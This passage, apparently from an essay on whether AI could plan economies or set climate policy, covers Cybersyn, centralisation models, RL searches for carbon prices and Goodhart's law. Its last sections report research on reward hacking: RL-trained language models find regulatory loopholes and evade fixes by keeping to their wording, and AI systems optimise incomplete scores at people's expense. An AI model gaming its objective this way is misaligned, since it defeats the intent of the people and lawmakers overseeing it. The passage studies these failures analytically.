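The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to halt the economy. Officials used it to find out which roads were open and to direct fuel, raw materials and trucks to where people needed them most. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day, and Medina credits it with helping the government survive. The conditions suited the network well because the government had an urgent and fairly simple goal, and the people sending the messages mostly wanted the government to succeed, so they had little reason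 to mislead it.

Flores concluded that Cybersyn could not fix the country's larger problems, which included runaway inflation, falling copper prices, a lack of foreign credit and black-market hoarding. Hoarding is the clearest example, because a merchant who hides flour to sell illegally will not report it by telex. During a second strike in August 1973, the network again helped officials find trucks and open roads, but it could not stop people from attacking the trucks.

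A military coup ended the government and the project on 11 September 1973. According to the summary of *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011), the system "was never completely implemented". The United States had also been working to sabotage Chile's economy. So neither Chile's economic troubles nor the network's success during the strike is good evidence about whether computer planning could replace markets.

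### How AI could move control to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that future AI systems that can do all the cognitive work people do would undermine much of Hayek's case. They model a company with a headquarters and several local managers, such as a chain of cafés, to work out who should own the shops and ovens. Ownership affects effort because a manager who owns her café can still earn money from it if she falls out with the chain, which gives her more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes.

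The model has two main quantities. λ is how many times more valuable an investment, such as the manager's effort to learn local tastes, becomes when headquarters runs the cafés together. α is the share of the value of her effort that she could realise without headquarters. With two cafés, central ownership is more efficient whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

If she could realise 20% alone, central ownership does better when coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also do better at a lower multiple.

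Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection. Suppose an oven is useless without the manager's knowledge of local tastes, and nobody can extract that knowledge from her. If headquarters owns the oven, it gains nothing and she has less reason to learn, so the company does better if she owns it.

AI changes this by turning her knowledge into data. A system can study sales records, transcripts and the choices of experienced staff, and headquarters can own and copy what it learns. The knowledge can then move with the oven, so the first condition applies again.

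Headquarters must also be able to use all this data. If a chain has *N* identical cafés but can process information about only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

If there are 100 cafés, α is still 20% and headquarters can keep track of 20 cafés, coordination has to make effort about six times as valuable before the condition guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the figure falls to about 1.2 times.

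The model gives good reason to think that AI could favour larger companies, but it is less informative about whole economies. A café chain buys its flour and ovens at market prices, which reflect what other people would do with them, and it loses money if it plans badly. A planner who replaced every market would have neither market prices nor competitors. In a footnote to his reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb also doubts that the model supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

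The incentive problem also remains. If headquarters can copy whatever a manager learns, she has less reason to learn it, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralisation could discourage people from investing in their skills. Somebody or something also still has to discover what the neighbourhood will like next year, because a system trained on the manager's past choices only has information about what it liked before. AI might do that by testing new products, but headquarters would then have to decide how many failed experiments to pay for.

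They list other reasons why some decisions might stay local: AI systems learn least about rare situations, signals take time to travel, and laws may require a human decision. They also think local decisions may work better during turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. That is a big concession to Hayek, who cared most about rapid change.

### The evidence so far

The model predicts larger companies, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence for this mostly predates modern AI. In the 1980s the American cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers' market share grew from less than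 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Studies of other industries also find that companies that invest more in information technology grow larger.

All of this fits the model but has other possible explanations. Investment firms bought up many small companies over the same period, and a chain can grow through takeovers without getting better at planning. Market share also doesn't show who makes the decisions, since a large chain can let its managers choose their own stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest testing the model more directly by checking whether companies centralise decisions after adopting AI.

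Goldfarb replies that AI could just as easily decentralize control. He points out that in many franchises, the hard-won knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while the local work follows a manual. If AI makes that knowledge easy to copy, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. He also expects AI to spread quickly. By late 2024, 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI. On online platforms such as Shopify, small sellers can share payment and delivery systems while making their own business decisions.

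Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards from the centre, but they think the centre will still have the advantage where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how strong this dependence (λ) is, which neither measures. It is probably strong for an airline, where one late plane delays several others, and weak for hairdressers.

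### Would Hayek change his mind?

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) concluded that AI could not make central planning more efficient than markets. One of his reasons is that a planner may have enough information and still do terrible things. He argues that Stalin had sufficient information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as possible, and that better AI would have made him more effective at this. Acemoglu also points out that Hayek was writing about how societies create information as well as how they process it.

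Acemoglu is more worried that markets themselves may become centralised if most people get their information from AI that a few companies control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that such companies could turn economic power into political power by lobbying and shaping what the public reads. Acemoglu concludes that decentralisation is still desirable but may now need regulation to protect it.

Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote Acemoglu asking whether Hayek would be happy with planning if planners had far more computing power. They treat Acemoglu as a supporter of the idea, but his own column contradicts this. They also object that an AI planner would have to track the relevant thoughts of everyone in the global economy in real time. That requirement is too strict, because a supermarket can order roughly the right amount of milk without knowing what its customers are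 thinking, and a planner would only have to do better than markets, which also make mistakes.

Their point about value is stronger. Nobody can say what water is worth to a farmer without knowing what the farmer would give up for it. A working note, *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, goes further, arguing that the important knowledge doesn't exist until people trade with something real at stake. For example, a commuter might say in a survey that she would pay €8 for a faster ferry, but choose the slow one when she has to pay the fare.

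If this is right, no amount of data collected beforehand can fully replace the choice, but some kinds of planning remain possible. Lange's board could set a ferry fare and see who buys a ticket. It would have more trouble with things nobody has made yet. In a market, a hundred inventors can back a hundred different ideas with their own or their investors' money, and most of them will be wrong. An AI planner could also fund a hundred experiments, but letting each team keep its profits and choose its own suppliers would recreate much of the market.

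Robson and Tosi also argue that a planner would have to predict other AI systems that are trying to predict it. They call this impossible, which goes too far, since companies already compete without predicting each other perfectly. But these other systems would make the incentive problem worse, because companies would get better at misleading the planner as the planner improved. The cannery's AI could send the planner slightly different claims every month and learn which ones bring in the most tin, much as the simulated workers in the AI Economist learned to avoid tax.

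AI could also distort markets. Robson and Tosi mention research in which AI traders tried to collude in simulated stock markets. If AI systems learned to fix the price of tin, the price would no longer reflect how scarce tin was, which would weaken Hayek's case for leaving such decisions to the market.

AI planning is more promising where a government already allocates something without a market and can measure it directly. A national blood service, for example, could let an AI system move blood between hospitals before it expires. Staff scan every bag, everyone wants less waste, and a mistake shows up within days. Hospitals might still exaggerate their expected needs, but the service could compare their requests with what they later used.

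Governments can also plan one part of a market and leave the rest to prices. For example, a government can limit the total amount of a pollutant and let companies trade permits to emit it. Officials choose the limit, but they don't need to know what it would cost each factory to pollute less. Companies have a reason to find that out themselves, because those that can cut pollution cheaply can sell their spare permits. An AI system could help officials choose the limit without that private information.

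## Could an AI system set climate policy?

A carbon price, like a market in pollution permits, leaves companies to find the cheapest ways to cut emissions, so setting one is a more plausible job for an AI system than planning a whole economy. Researchers have begun using AI systems to search for climate policies in computer models, and the systems find policies that score well in those models. But the right price also depends on how much people today should give up for people who will live in a hundred years, which climate science can't settle. A worldwide price would also require governments to cooperate, even though each gains by leaving emissions cuts to the others.

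### From a carbon price to warming

An integrated assessment model is a computer model that combines the economy, energy use and the climate so that people can compare policies. An official might enter a carbon price that starts at €60 a tonne and rises by €5 every year. The economic part estimates how much coal, oil and gas people would still burn at each price, and the resulting emissions. The climate part adds these to the carbon already in the air and calculates the warming. Many models then use a "damage function" to convert warming into lost output, such as from flooded towns and failed harvests. They add the cost of cutting emissions, such as closing a power station early, and the official can compare the total with that of a carbon price that rises faster.

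Every step depends on assumptions, and damage is especially hard to estimate because no modern economy has experienced 3°C of warming. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) uses a small model in which damage rises with the fourth power of warming, so going from 1.5°C to 2°C roughly triples it (2⁴ ÷ 1.5⁴ ≈ 3.2). If damage rose with the square of warming, the same half-degree would increase it by only 78%.

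People mostly use these models to test policies that somebody has already thought of. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) describes how to use them to search for policies instead. Researchers let a learning system set the policies in the model and score the system on the results, much as Zheng and colleagues did with the tax planner in the AI Economist. Here too, the modellers choose the score, and the policy can be no more valid than the simulator.

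### Cooperation in a three-variable world

The earliest of these experiments used a simple model that tracks the excess carbon in the air, the economy's output and society's knowledge of renewable energy. Output would grow by 3% a year without climate damage, but damage rises in proportion to the carbon and cancels all growth at 350 billion tonnes. The simulation starts at 240 billion tonnes, where damage already cuts growth by about 2.1 percentage points (3 × 240 ÷ 350). Each year the AI system can do nothing, halve the economy's underlying growth rate, halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, or do both. If it never acts, the economy ends up stagnant and dependent on fossil fuels.

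In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023), Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues gave a single system control of this simulated world and scored it in three ways. The systems succeeded most consistently when they took drastic action early. After about fifty years, their behaviour depended more on how they were scored. When the score penalised each policy measure, the system did nothing as often as it could. Wolf and colleagues call the implications modest because the model is simple. The model also leaves out how a government would persuade people to accept half the growth.

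It also treats the world as one decision-maker. In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024), up to eight agents each run their own economy but share one atmosphere. When all of them aimed to stay far from both climate and economic disaster, groups of six or eight reached the low-carbon future in 90% to 94% of runs after long training. They rarely succeeded when their goals conflicted. An agent rewarded only for its own output could still reach the low-carbon future, because carbon damages output, but this happened much less often. An agent rewarded for putting carbon in the air overpowered one trying to remove it.

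No real government wants carbon for its own sake, as the researchers more or less concede. In a more realistic test, two agents had the same goal, but one was shielded from climate damage. The shielded agent earned more, and the pair reached the low-carbon future less often. So a shared goal was not enough when one agent could pollute without suffering the damage.

### Searching for a carbon price

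*GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026, comes closer to the real job of setting a carbon price. It is built around GCAM, a much larger model that covers energy, water, land, the economy and the climate. The AI system sets a single world carbon price, from zero to a nominal $1,000 a tonne, for each of seven five-year periods from 2025 to 2060. The software also lists controls for clean-energy subsidies, closing coal plants and removing carbon from the air, but these have no effect yet.

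The score gives 40% of the weight to climate, 30% to cost, 15% to inequality and 15% to avoiding jumps in electricity prices. In each period when the temperature *T* is above 1.5°C, the climate and cost penalties add up to

0.4 × (*T* − 1.5)² + 3*C*

where *C* is carbon-tax revenue as a share of economic output. At 2°C the first part is 0.1, the same penalty as a carbon tax that raises 3.3% of output. People who think the extra half-degree is worse than that can accept every forecast in the model and still reject its choice of price.

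*C* is also a poor proxy for cost. A government can return the revenue to households, so the revenue is not a loss to the country. A price high enough to end all emissions would raise no revenue, so the score would count its cost as zero, even if replacing the power stations was expensive. The inequality measure compares emissions per person across five world regions. It would improve if emissions in the richest region fell to the level of the others, regardless of who paid for the change.

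Zhang and colleagues tested seven methods in ten runs each. The table shows the results for one of three similar settings. Each score is an average that leaves out the most extreme runs, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Attempts per run | Best score | Runs that met 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search (CMA-ES) | 24 | −0.708 | 10 of 10 |
| Statistical search started by a language model | 24 | −0.847 | 10 of 10 |
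| Reinforcement learning | 5 | −0.850 | 0 of 10 |
| Statistical search | 24 | −0.900 | 10 of 10 |
| Random price paths | 24 | −0.918 | 8 of 10 |
| Language model choosing each price in turn | 3 | −1.045 | 6 of 10 |
| Fixed price paths | 3 | −1.229 | 0 of 10 |

The method that scored best is a conventional algorithm that tries six price paths at a time and moves towards those with the best results. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had only three attempts when it worked alone, so the table doesn't show that it is worse at the task. The reinforcement-learning system, which had trained in a simplified stand-in for GCAM, set the carbon price to zero every time and let warming reach 2.26°C. Yet it scored better than the ordinary statistical search, which found a way to meet the target in every run. A zero carbon price often scored better than policies that kept warming below 2°C.

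Even these results may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found faults in how the software ran GCAM and read its results. For one price path, it had recorded a temperature of −0.66°C in 2060, with less than half as much carbon dioxide in the air as before the industrial revolution. When they reran it without a faulty check in the software, the temperature was 1.96°C. They don't know how much such errors changed the ranking. Correcting the final temperatures wouldn't be enough, because some of the methods had used faulty readings to decide what to try next. A search can also favour price paths that trigger such a fault, because a falsely low temperature brings no climate penalty. More than a fifth of the 3,210 attempts also failed to finish.

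An AI system can keep economic, climate and fairness goals separate instead of combining them into one score. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this. It produces a set of policies, none of which can do better on one goal without doing worse on another, and policymakers choose among them. This leaves people to weigh the goals against each other, although someone still has to decide how to add up costs and benefits that fall in different decades.

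### How much the future counts

GCAM-Gym simply adds up its seven periods. A degree of warming therefore counts as much in 2060 as in 2030, while anything that happens after 2060 counts for nothing. Economists more often discount the future, as in the flood-barrier example, and many choose the rate with the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate and *g*, the only forecast among the four terms, is the growth in income per person. *ρ* (rho) is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year further into the future. *η* (eta) is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

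Suppose two advisers agree that incomes will grow by 1.3% a year and that a policy would prevent $1 trillion of damage 100 years from now, but disagree about *ρ* and *η*. With continuous discounting, preventing that damage is worth $1 trillion × e^(−100*r*) today.

| | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| *ρ* and *η* | 0.1% and 1 | 1.5% and 2 |
| Discount rate *r* | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Weight on the welfare of people in 100 years | 90% | 22% |
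| Value of an extra dollar to those richer people | 27 cents | 7 cents |
| Value today of preventing the damage | $247 billion | $17 billion |

If the policy costs $100 billion now, the first adviser will recommend it and the second will reject it. A better climate model would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about the climate.

The choice of *ρ* is about fairness between generations. A philosopher might argue that people shouldn't count for less because they are born later, just as they shouldn't for being born abroad, and set *ρ* just above zero to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Others reply that people may care more about their own children than about strangers in the next century, and that a very low *ρ* could demand enormous sacrifices from the living because so many people are yet to be born.

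*η* represents how much weight we give to fairness between rich and poor. At 1.3% growth, people in 100 years will be about 3.7 times as rich, so a high *η* makes it look unfair to ask today's poorer population to pay for their benefit. But the same *η* should also apply between rich and poor people alive now. If *η* is 2, an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone with twice the income, so a government that uses this value to justify a low carbon price also has a strong reason to send money to poorer countries.

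The average growth rate can overstate income growth for the people who suffer most. If the damage falls on farmers whose incomes never grow, *g* is zero for them and *η* has no effect. Preventing $1 trillion of damage to them is then worth $905 billion today to the first adviser and $223 billion to the second.

An AI system could try to infer *ρ* and *η* from how much people save or what interest rates they accept. But savings mostly show how people weigh their own present against their own future, and people who aren't born yet can't take part in the market. The system could survey voters instead, but someone would have to decide whether to use the average answer and whether to give future generations any protection from it.

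Parliament could write both values into law and let the system calculate the price, which would be close to Sætra's division between political goals and technical means. It could also ask for the price under several values before choosing. If it does neither, the engineers will choose, perhaps without meaning to. In the experiment with several economies, an agent could earn more reward by slowing down its carbon-favoring rival forever than by reaching the low-carbon future. The researchers removed this incentive by discounting later rewards. That is a reasonable fix in a toy model, but in a system that set real policy it would also make future generations count for less.

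### The argument for a green Leviathan

Voters who pay for a carbon price today may never see most of the benefit, so some people doubt that democracies will act in time. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh examines the most drastic conclusion drawn from this doubt in his book *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021). The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that life without a strong central government would be a war of all against all, so brutal that people should accept an absolute ruler, the Leviathan. In the climate version of this argument, warming could threaten human survival and lead to a similar war. Its conclusion is that a global authority must force people to restrain themselves if they won't do so voluntarily, and that this authority should be an AI system if humans aren't intelligent enough for the task.

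Coeckelbergh rejects this conclusion. *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change* (Ritter, 2022), a review of his book, retells its opening story, in which an environmental militant leaves prison after twenty years and finds that the planet has been saved. But smart technology now controls how everyone behaves, so he has left one prison for another. In a later essay, *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, Coeckelbergh (2023) compares such an AI ruler to Dostoyevsky's Grand Inquisitor, who thinks people should be relieved of the burden of freedom. Coeckelbergh calls the scenario science fiction but thinks the conflict between freedom and effective climate policy is real.

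He answers that people don't have to choose between doing as they like and obeying a dictator. He understands freedom as the real ability to live a good life with others, which droughts and floods also take away. Taxes and trade rules that limit some choices can therefore protect freedom if people adopt them democratically. He is more suspicious of software that quietly steers people, say by making a meatless dish the easiest one to order, because it bypasses their reasoning even though it leaves the choice open.

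Ritter reasonably asks whether strong democratic institutions with global reach are politically possible, but that question is harder for supporters of a green Leviathan to answer. Governments that refuse to share power with an assembly where they have a vote are unlikely to give it to a machine that can overrule them. If they refuse, someone would have to impose the machine by force, which could start a war over who controls it without helping the climate.

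Supporters could settle for a more limited role, such as giving an AI system emergency powers inside one country. Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, point out that traditional emergency rule at least gives power to an identifiable body for a limited time. AI that spreads through everyday administration has neither safeguard, so officials could keep justifying it as an emergency measure long after the emergency has ended. A law could fix part of this by naming a responsible minister and setting an expiry date.

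Machen and Pearce also warn that AI could narrow the options before any public debate begins. GCAM-Gym is a small example. Its only working control is a carbon price, so a system using it can never recommend closing coal plants. Some relevant knowledge is hard to put into numbers. An AI system that manages farmland to maximise yields and carbon savings might displace inherited ways of managing land that serve the wider ecosystem. Machen and Pearce expect influence to pass from ecologists and atmospheric physicists to modellers and software engineers, and they fear that the values people express in citizens' climate assemblies could be left out of the decision.

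Most of this is a forecast based on other fields rather than evidence of how AI has affected climate policy. Biswas and colleagues' method produces a set of policies, which suggests that AI can also widen a debate. Machen and Pearce would treat AI as one source of knowledge among many, rather than ban it, and let both experts and the public argue about the values built into it. They also urge caution because decisions made without debate can provoke resistance. In 2020, after cancelling exams because of Covid-19, the British government used a statistical model to assign school-leaving grades, then abandoned the results when students protested. Even if an AI system set a carbon price quickly, the price would do little for the climate if the government dropped it after a month of protests.

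### Knowledge or agreement?

An AI system would help most if governments were failing because they didn't know what to do, which is true in some areas. Michalak and Platt (2026) say in *The Algorithmic Planet* that AI works best where people can soon check its answers. On power grids, for example, operators learn within hours whether a wind power forecast was right. Another example is contrails, the white trails that aircraft leave in cold, humid air, which can spread into thin clouds and trap heat. Satellites can show whether a contrail formed, although not how much warming a prevented contrail would have caused. About 5% of the distance flown produces lasting contrails, and 15% of those cause 80% of the warming from such contrails. Airlines could avoid most of this warming by rerouting about 0.75% of the distance they fly (5% × 15%), often with a small change of altitude.

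Setting a carbon price for decades ahead is much harder to check. Michalak and Platt place long-term climate projection at the far end of their scale, because the climate is moving away from the conditions in the historical record. A learning system can learn little about how an ice sheet collapses from data that don't include a collapse. But governments still burn coal even though they already know that burning less would reduce warming.

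Moll-Elsborg and colleagues showed how this can happen even when nobody is ignorant. They gave four simulated countries identical costs, identical damage and the same view of the world, and let them act every year from 2016 to 2085. When all four made the same moderate effort to cut emissions, each scored −21.78 in the version with medium damage. If one did less, its score improved to −21.69 while the others' scores fell to −21.87. The countries could also propose and accept promises, but when there was no penalty for breaking them, the group did worse than with equal effort.

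The researchers then penalised broken promises on one type of cut, methane. The table shows the range over three runs.

| Penalty | Combined score, before penalties | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56°C |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48°C |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47°C |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48°C |

A low penalty for breaking promises improved the result, though countries still broke some. A medium penalty stopped them from breaking any. A high penalty did too, but mostly because countries promised less. The four countries were identical, unlike the United States and Bangladesh, and Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. Real differences in wealth and exposure to climate damage would probably make agreement harder.

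Trade can also be used to enforce promises. In *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022), fictitious regions negotiate agreements and then choose their climate and economic policies, typically in five-year steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that in this model a climate club, whose members charge tariffs on imports from outsiders, held together in the configurations tested. Different negotiating rules also led to different climates, even with the same underlying economies.

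So the larger obstacle is agreement, at least for a worldwide price. Giving an AI system authority to set that price wouldn't remove it, because countries would first have to agree to obey the system and then resist the temptation to leave, like the two countries sharing a fishing ground. They might find it easier to agree once on a formula than to negotiate a new price every year. But the formula would need values for *ρ* and *η*, and a poor country that must give up income now for people who will be better off has good reason to want a higher *η* than a rich country does.

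AI could help more with checking whether countries keep their promises. Michalak and Platt describe systems that find methane plumes in satellite images, including leaks from oil and gas fields, though researchers have few confirmed leaks to train them on. With these systems, a government could learn within weeks that a trading partner was breaking its promise. Its ministers would still have to decide whether to impose a tariff, which would also raise prices for their own voters.

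## What happens when a system optimises the wrong measure?

An AI system that governs would work to raise a score, and the score would almost certainly leave out something people care about. The AI Economist's score, for instance, left out how hard people worked. This omission may do little harm at first, because many changes that raise the score also help people. But a system that keeps optimising can eventually raise its score by making people worse off, and a more capable system can take this further.

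### Four ways a measure fails

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law, as people now usually put it, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern, both writing in the 1990s.

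Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some measures remain much more reliable than others when a system optimises them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons why a measure can fail, each of which calls for a different precaution.

Luck is one reason a measure can mislead. Suppose a labour ministry tries many job-training programmes and expands the ones with the best results. A programme can do well because it is good or because a factory happened to open nearby. If luck and quality vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a programme that beat the average by 12 points will really be about 6 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this. The ministry should still expand the programmes with the best results, but it should expect them to do less well than they did in the trial.

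Choosing the options with the best scores can backfire if a few scores contain very large errors. For example, a ministry might have 1,000 programmes that raise employment by anything from 0 to 20 points, spread evenly. For ten of them, the true figure is 6, but a clerk misplaces the decimal point and records 60. If the ministry expands the 200 programmes with the highest recorded figures, they will raise employment by about 17.5 points on average. If it expands only the top ten, it gets the ten errors and an average of 6. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves more generally that choosing only the highest scorers gives worse results when very large errors are common enough compared with very large successes.

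A measure may also work only within the range where people have tested it. A health ministry might study hospitals that were 70% to 85% full and find that the fuller ones treated more patients per euro. If an AI system with the goal of filling beds then pushed every hospital to 99%, a flu outbreak would leave patients in corridors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than bad luck, because a measure can stop working suddenly.

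Sometimes a measure and a goal rise together only because something else raises both. Children with library cards may read better because parents who read to their children also take them to the library. If so, a government that posts a card to every child won't improve their reading. Acting on a measure can also make it less reliable, even when everyone understands the causes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the regulator builds many in one place, they slow the wind.

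People can game the measure. According to a well-known but possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Under an AI government, companies could use their own AI systems to search for the cheapest way to look compliant. The governing AI could also game the measure itself through reward hacking, which means raising its score in ways its designers did not intend.

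### A budget with one thing missing

A small model shows how a score can improve while people's lives get worse. A region has €100 million to divide between hospitals (*x*) and home care for elderly people (*y*), both in millions. Both matter equally, but each extra million does less good than the one before:

welfare = √*x* + √*y*, where *x* + *y* = 100

Hospitals record every treatment, but nobody records whether an old man had help getting dressed, so the designers score the AI system only on recorded hospital treatments. The system starts with €30 million for hospitals and keeps moving money to them from home care.

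| Hospitals (*x*), which is also the score | Home care (*y*) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 13.84 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

Up to €50 million, the system does some good, because hospitals were short of money. After €70 million, people are worse off than before the system started. The last million adds only 0.05 to the benefit from hospitals and subtracts 1 from the benefit from home care. The score rises at every step, so an official who watched only the score would see steady progress.

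A trial could make this worse. If the region tested the system for a year and hospital spending rose from €30 million to €50 million, independent evaluators would find that both welfare and the score had risen. They might reasonably conclude that hospital spending was a good measure of welfare, although it would soon stop being reliable.

### When the score leaves anything out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a much more general result. In its model, a person cares about several attributes, such as health, clean air and free time, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so one attribute can't keep rising unless another falls. The system's score depends on only some of the attributes, and the system keeps raising that score as far as resources allow.

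If the system eventually settles on one state of the world, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because, as with home care, the system could raise the score by moving any resources that still support a missing attribute.

How much harm this does depends on two further conditions. The first is that any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad for people overall. (Mathematically, for every level of welfare *u*, the set of possible states with welfare of at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Roughly speaking, this is true when people care less and less about gaining more of something they already have a lot of. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the score can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the system will eventually push people's welfare down to or below any given level,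 however low. This happens whichever attributes the designers include in the score, as long as they leave at least one out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, but they score the system on only two of these. Total welfare rises at first and later falls, whichever two they choose.

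The home-care example meets only part of the second condition, because spending can't fall below zero and welfare never falls below 10. Losses can be larger elsewhere, as when a clean lake becomes poisonous or a pension fund with savings falls into debt.

The theorem shows where a system ends up if nobody stops it, but not how long that takes. It also assumes that the system can trade away everything people care about. A system that only sets parking charges can't empty a pension fund to improve its score, even if its designers chose the score badly. The theorem is therefore a better argument against giving one system control of a whole economy than against giving it a narrow task.

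### Two remedies and their conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that two remedies work in their model. The first is to prevent the system from changing anything its score doesn't measure, so that any rise in the score is a real gain.

In the budget example, limiting the system's impact would keep home care at €70 million, which leaves hospitals at €30 million. The system would do no harm, but it would also be useless. Limiting impact works better when a system can move money between several things it does measure. It is also hard in practice, because the designers would have to protect many things that nobody has listed.

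The second remedy is to keep updating the objective. At each review, people base the score on the attributes that currently do the most good for the resources they use. They change the score, or stop the system, once that is no longer true. The region would score the system on hospitals until spending reached €50 million, then stop it.

This works only if the system changes things slowly enough for people to react. Suppose the region holds a review every year. If the system moves €5 million a year, hospital spending reaches €50 million at the fourth review and welfare is at its highest. If it moves €60 million a year, spending reaches €90 million by the first review, and welfare has fallen to 12.65. A government that delegates decisions to make them faster would also need more frequent reviews, or a limit on how much the system can change between them.

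The proof also assumes that the system wastes nothing, so it cuts home care only to pay for more hospital care. Without that assumption, the system might wreck home care for a tiny gain in hospital care. Then the only way to guarantee that people lose nothing is to switch the system off immediately.

Using both remedies can lead to the best possible outcome, but at every review people would need to know how much good each attribute was doing compared with the others. The model has only one person, whose preferences are consistent. Millions of people in a country disagree, so each review would reopen the argument about *w*, the weight on household costs in the carbon-price example.

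### Teaching a model to score well under real rules

Laws are imperfect measures too, because their thresholds and exceptions only partly capture what legislators wanted. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would exploit that gap when trained only to score well.

Researchers built 72 simulated systems of rules. For 32 of them, they took real regulations whose loopholes authorities had later closed, and removed the fixes. Another 20 had invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those invented rules into fictional worlds.

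The model being trained reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes plans in ordinary language. A second language model identifies which of the simulation's actions each plan uses, predicts the outcome and scores the plan. The first model is then trained on these scores by reinforcement learning. After each round, the software adds a rule to close any loophole that succeeded. Plans that break these rules earn nothing, so the model has to find another way to score.

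In one simulation, the model planned a traveller's flights and earned a point for every dollar saved. A ticket to a distant city with a stop on the way can cost less than a ticket to the stop itself. The model's plan included buying such a ticket and leaving the airport at the stop. The traveller was to take only hand luggage, because the airline would send checked bags to the final city, and not link the booking to a frequent-flyer account. The plan exploited gaps that nine of the ten fixes on the researchers' list address.

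The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found. The three alternatives to reinforcement learning used the same number of plans but left the model unchanged.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Writing all the plans at once | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated attempts as loopholes close | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
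| Combining and varying earlier prompts | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

After reinforcement learning, about 91% of the strategies the model found in the real rules matched a known fix. But the model had already found more than half of the loopholes in those rules before reinforcement learning, and in the fictional worlds it did better without it. The real loopholes were also public, so the text the model learned from before the experiment may have described them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that language models can find loopholes when they pursue a score than that reinforcement learning causes them to do so.

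Models trained only on the real regulations found more loopholes in the planted and fictional sets than models trained on those sets directly. The best version was more than 15 percentage points ahead on both. Picking the best version after testing exaggerates the lead, but the result suggests that the models learned something general about finding loopholes.

Closing loopholes one at a time didn't stop the models. When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the simulations, scores peaked early, but the model kept finding new loopholes. Under the rules for drug patents and credit cards, it learned to follow the wording of each fix while still using the same trick. Making penalties up to 20 times as large mostly delayed the first loophole. When the researchers asked the model to check its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

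Liu and colleagues present this as evidence of a mechanism. They did not measure any real economic damage or test whether experts or monitoring after deployment would catch the exploits. They also relied on a language model to judge whether a strategy matched a known loophole, though it agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases.

In the airline simulation, the model acts for a citizen, not a government. But a parliament that delegated a decision would have to write down the system's goal, and the system could meet that goal as written while defeating parliament's purpose. As with the tax simulations, parliament could also use such a model to look for loopholes in a draft law, provided experts checked what it found.

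### Robodebt

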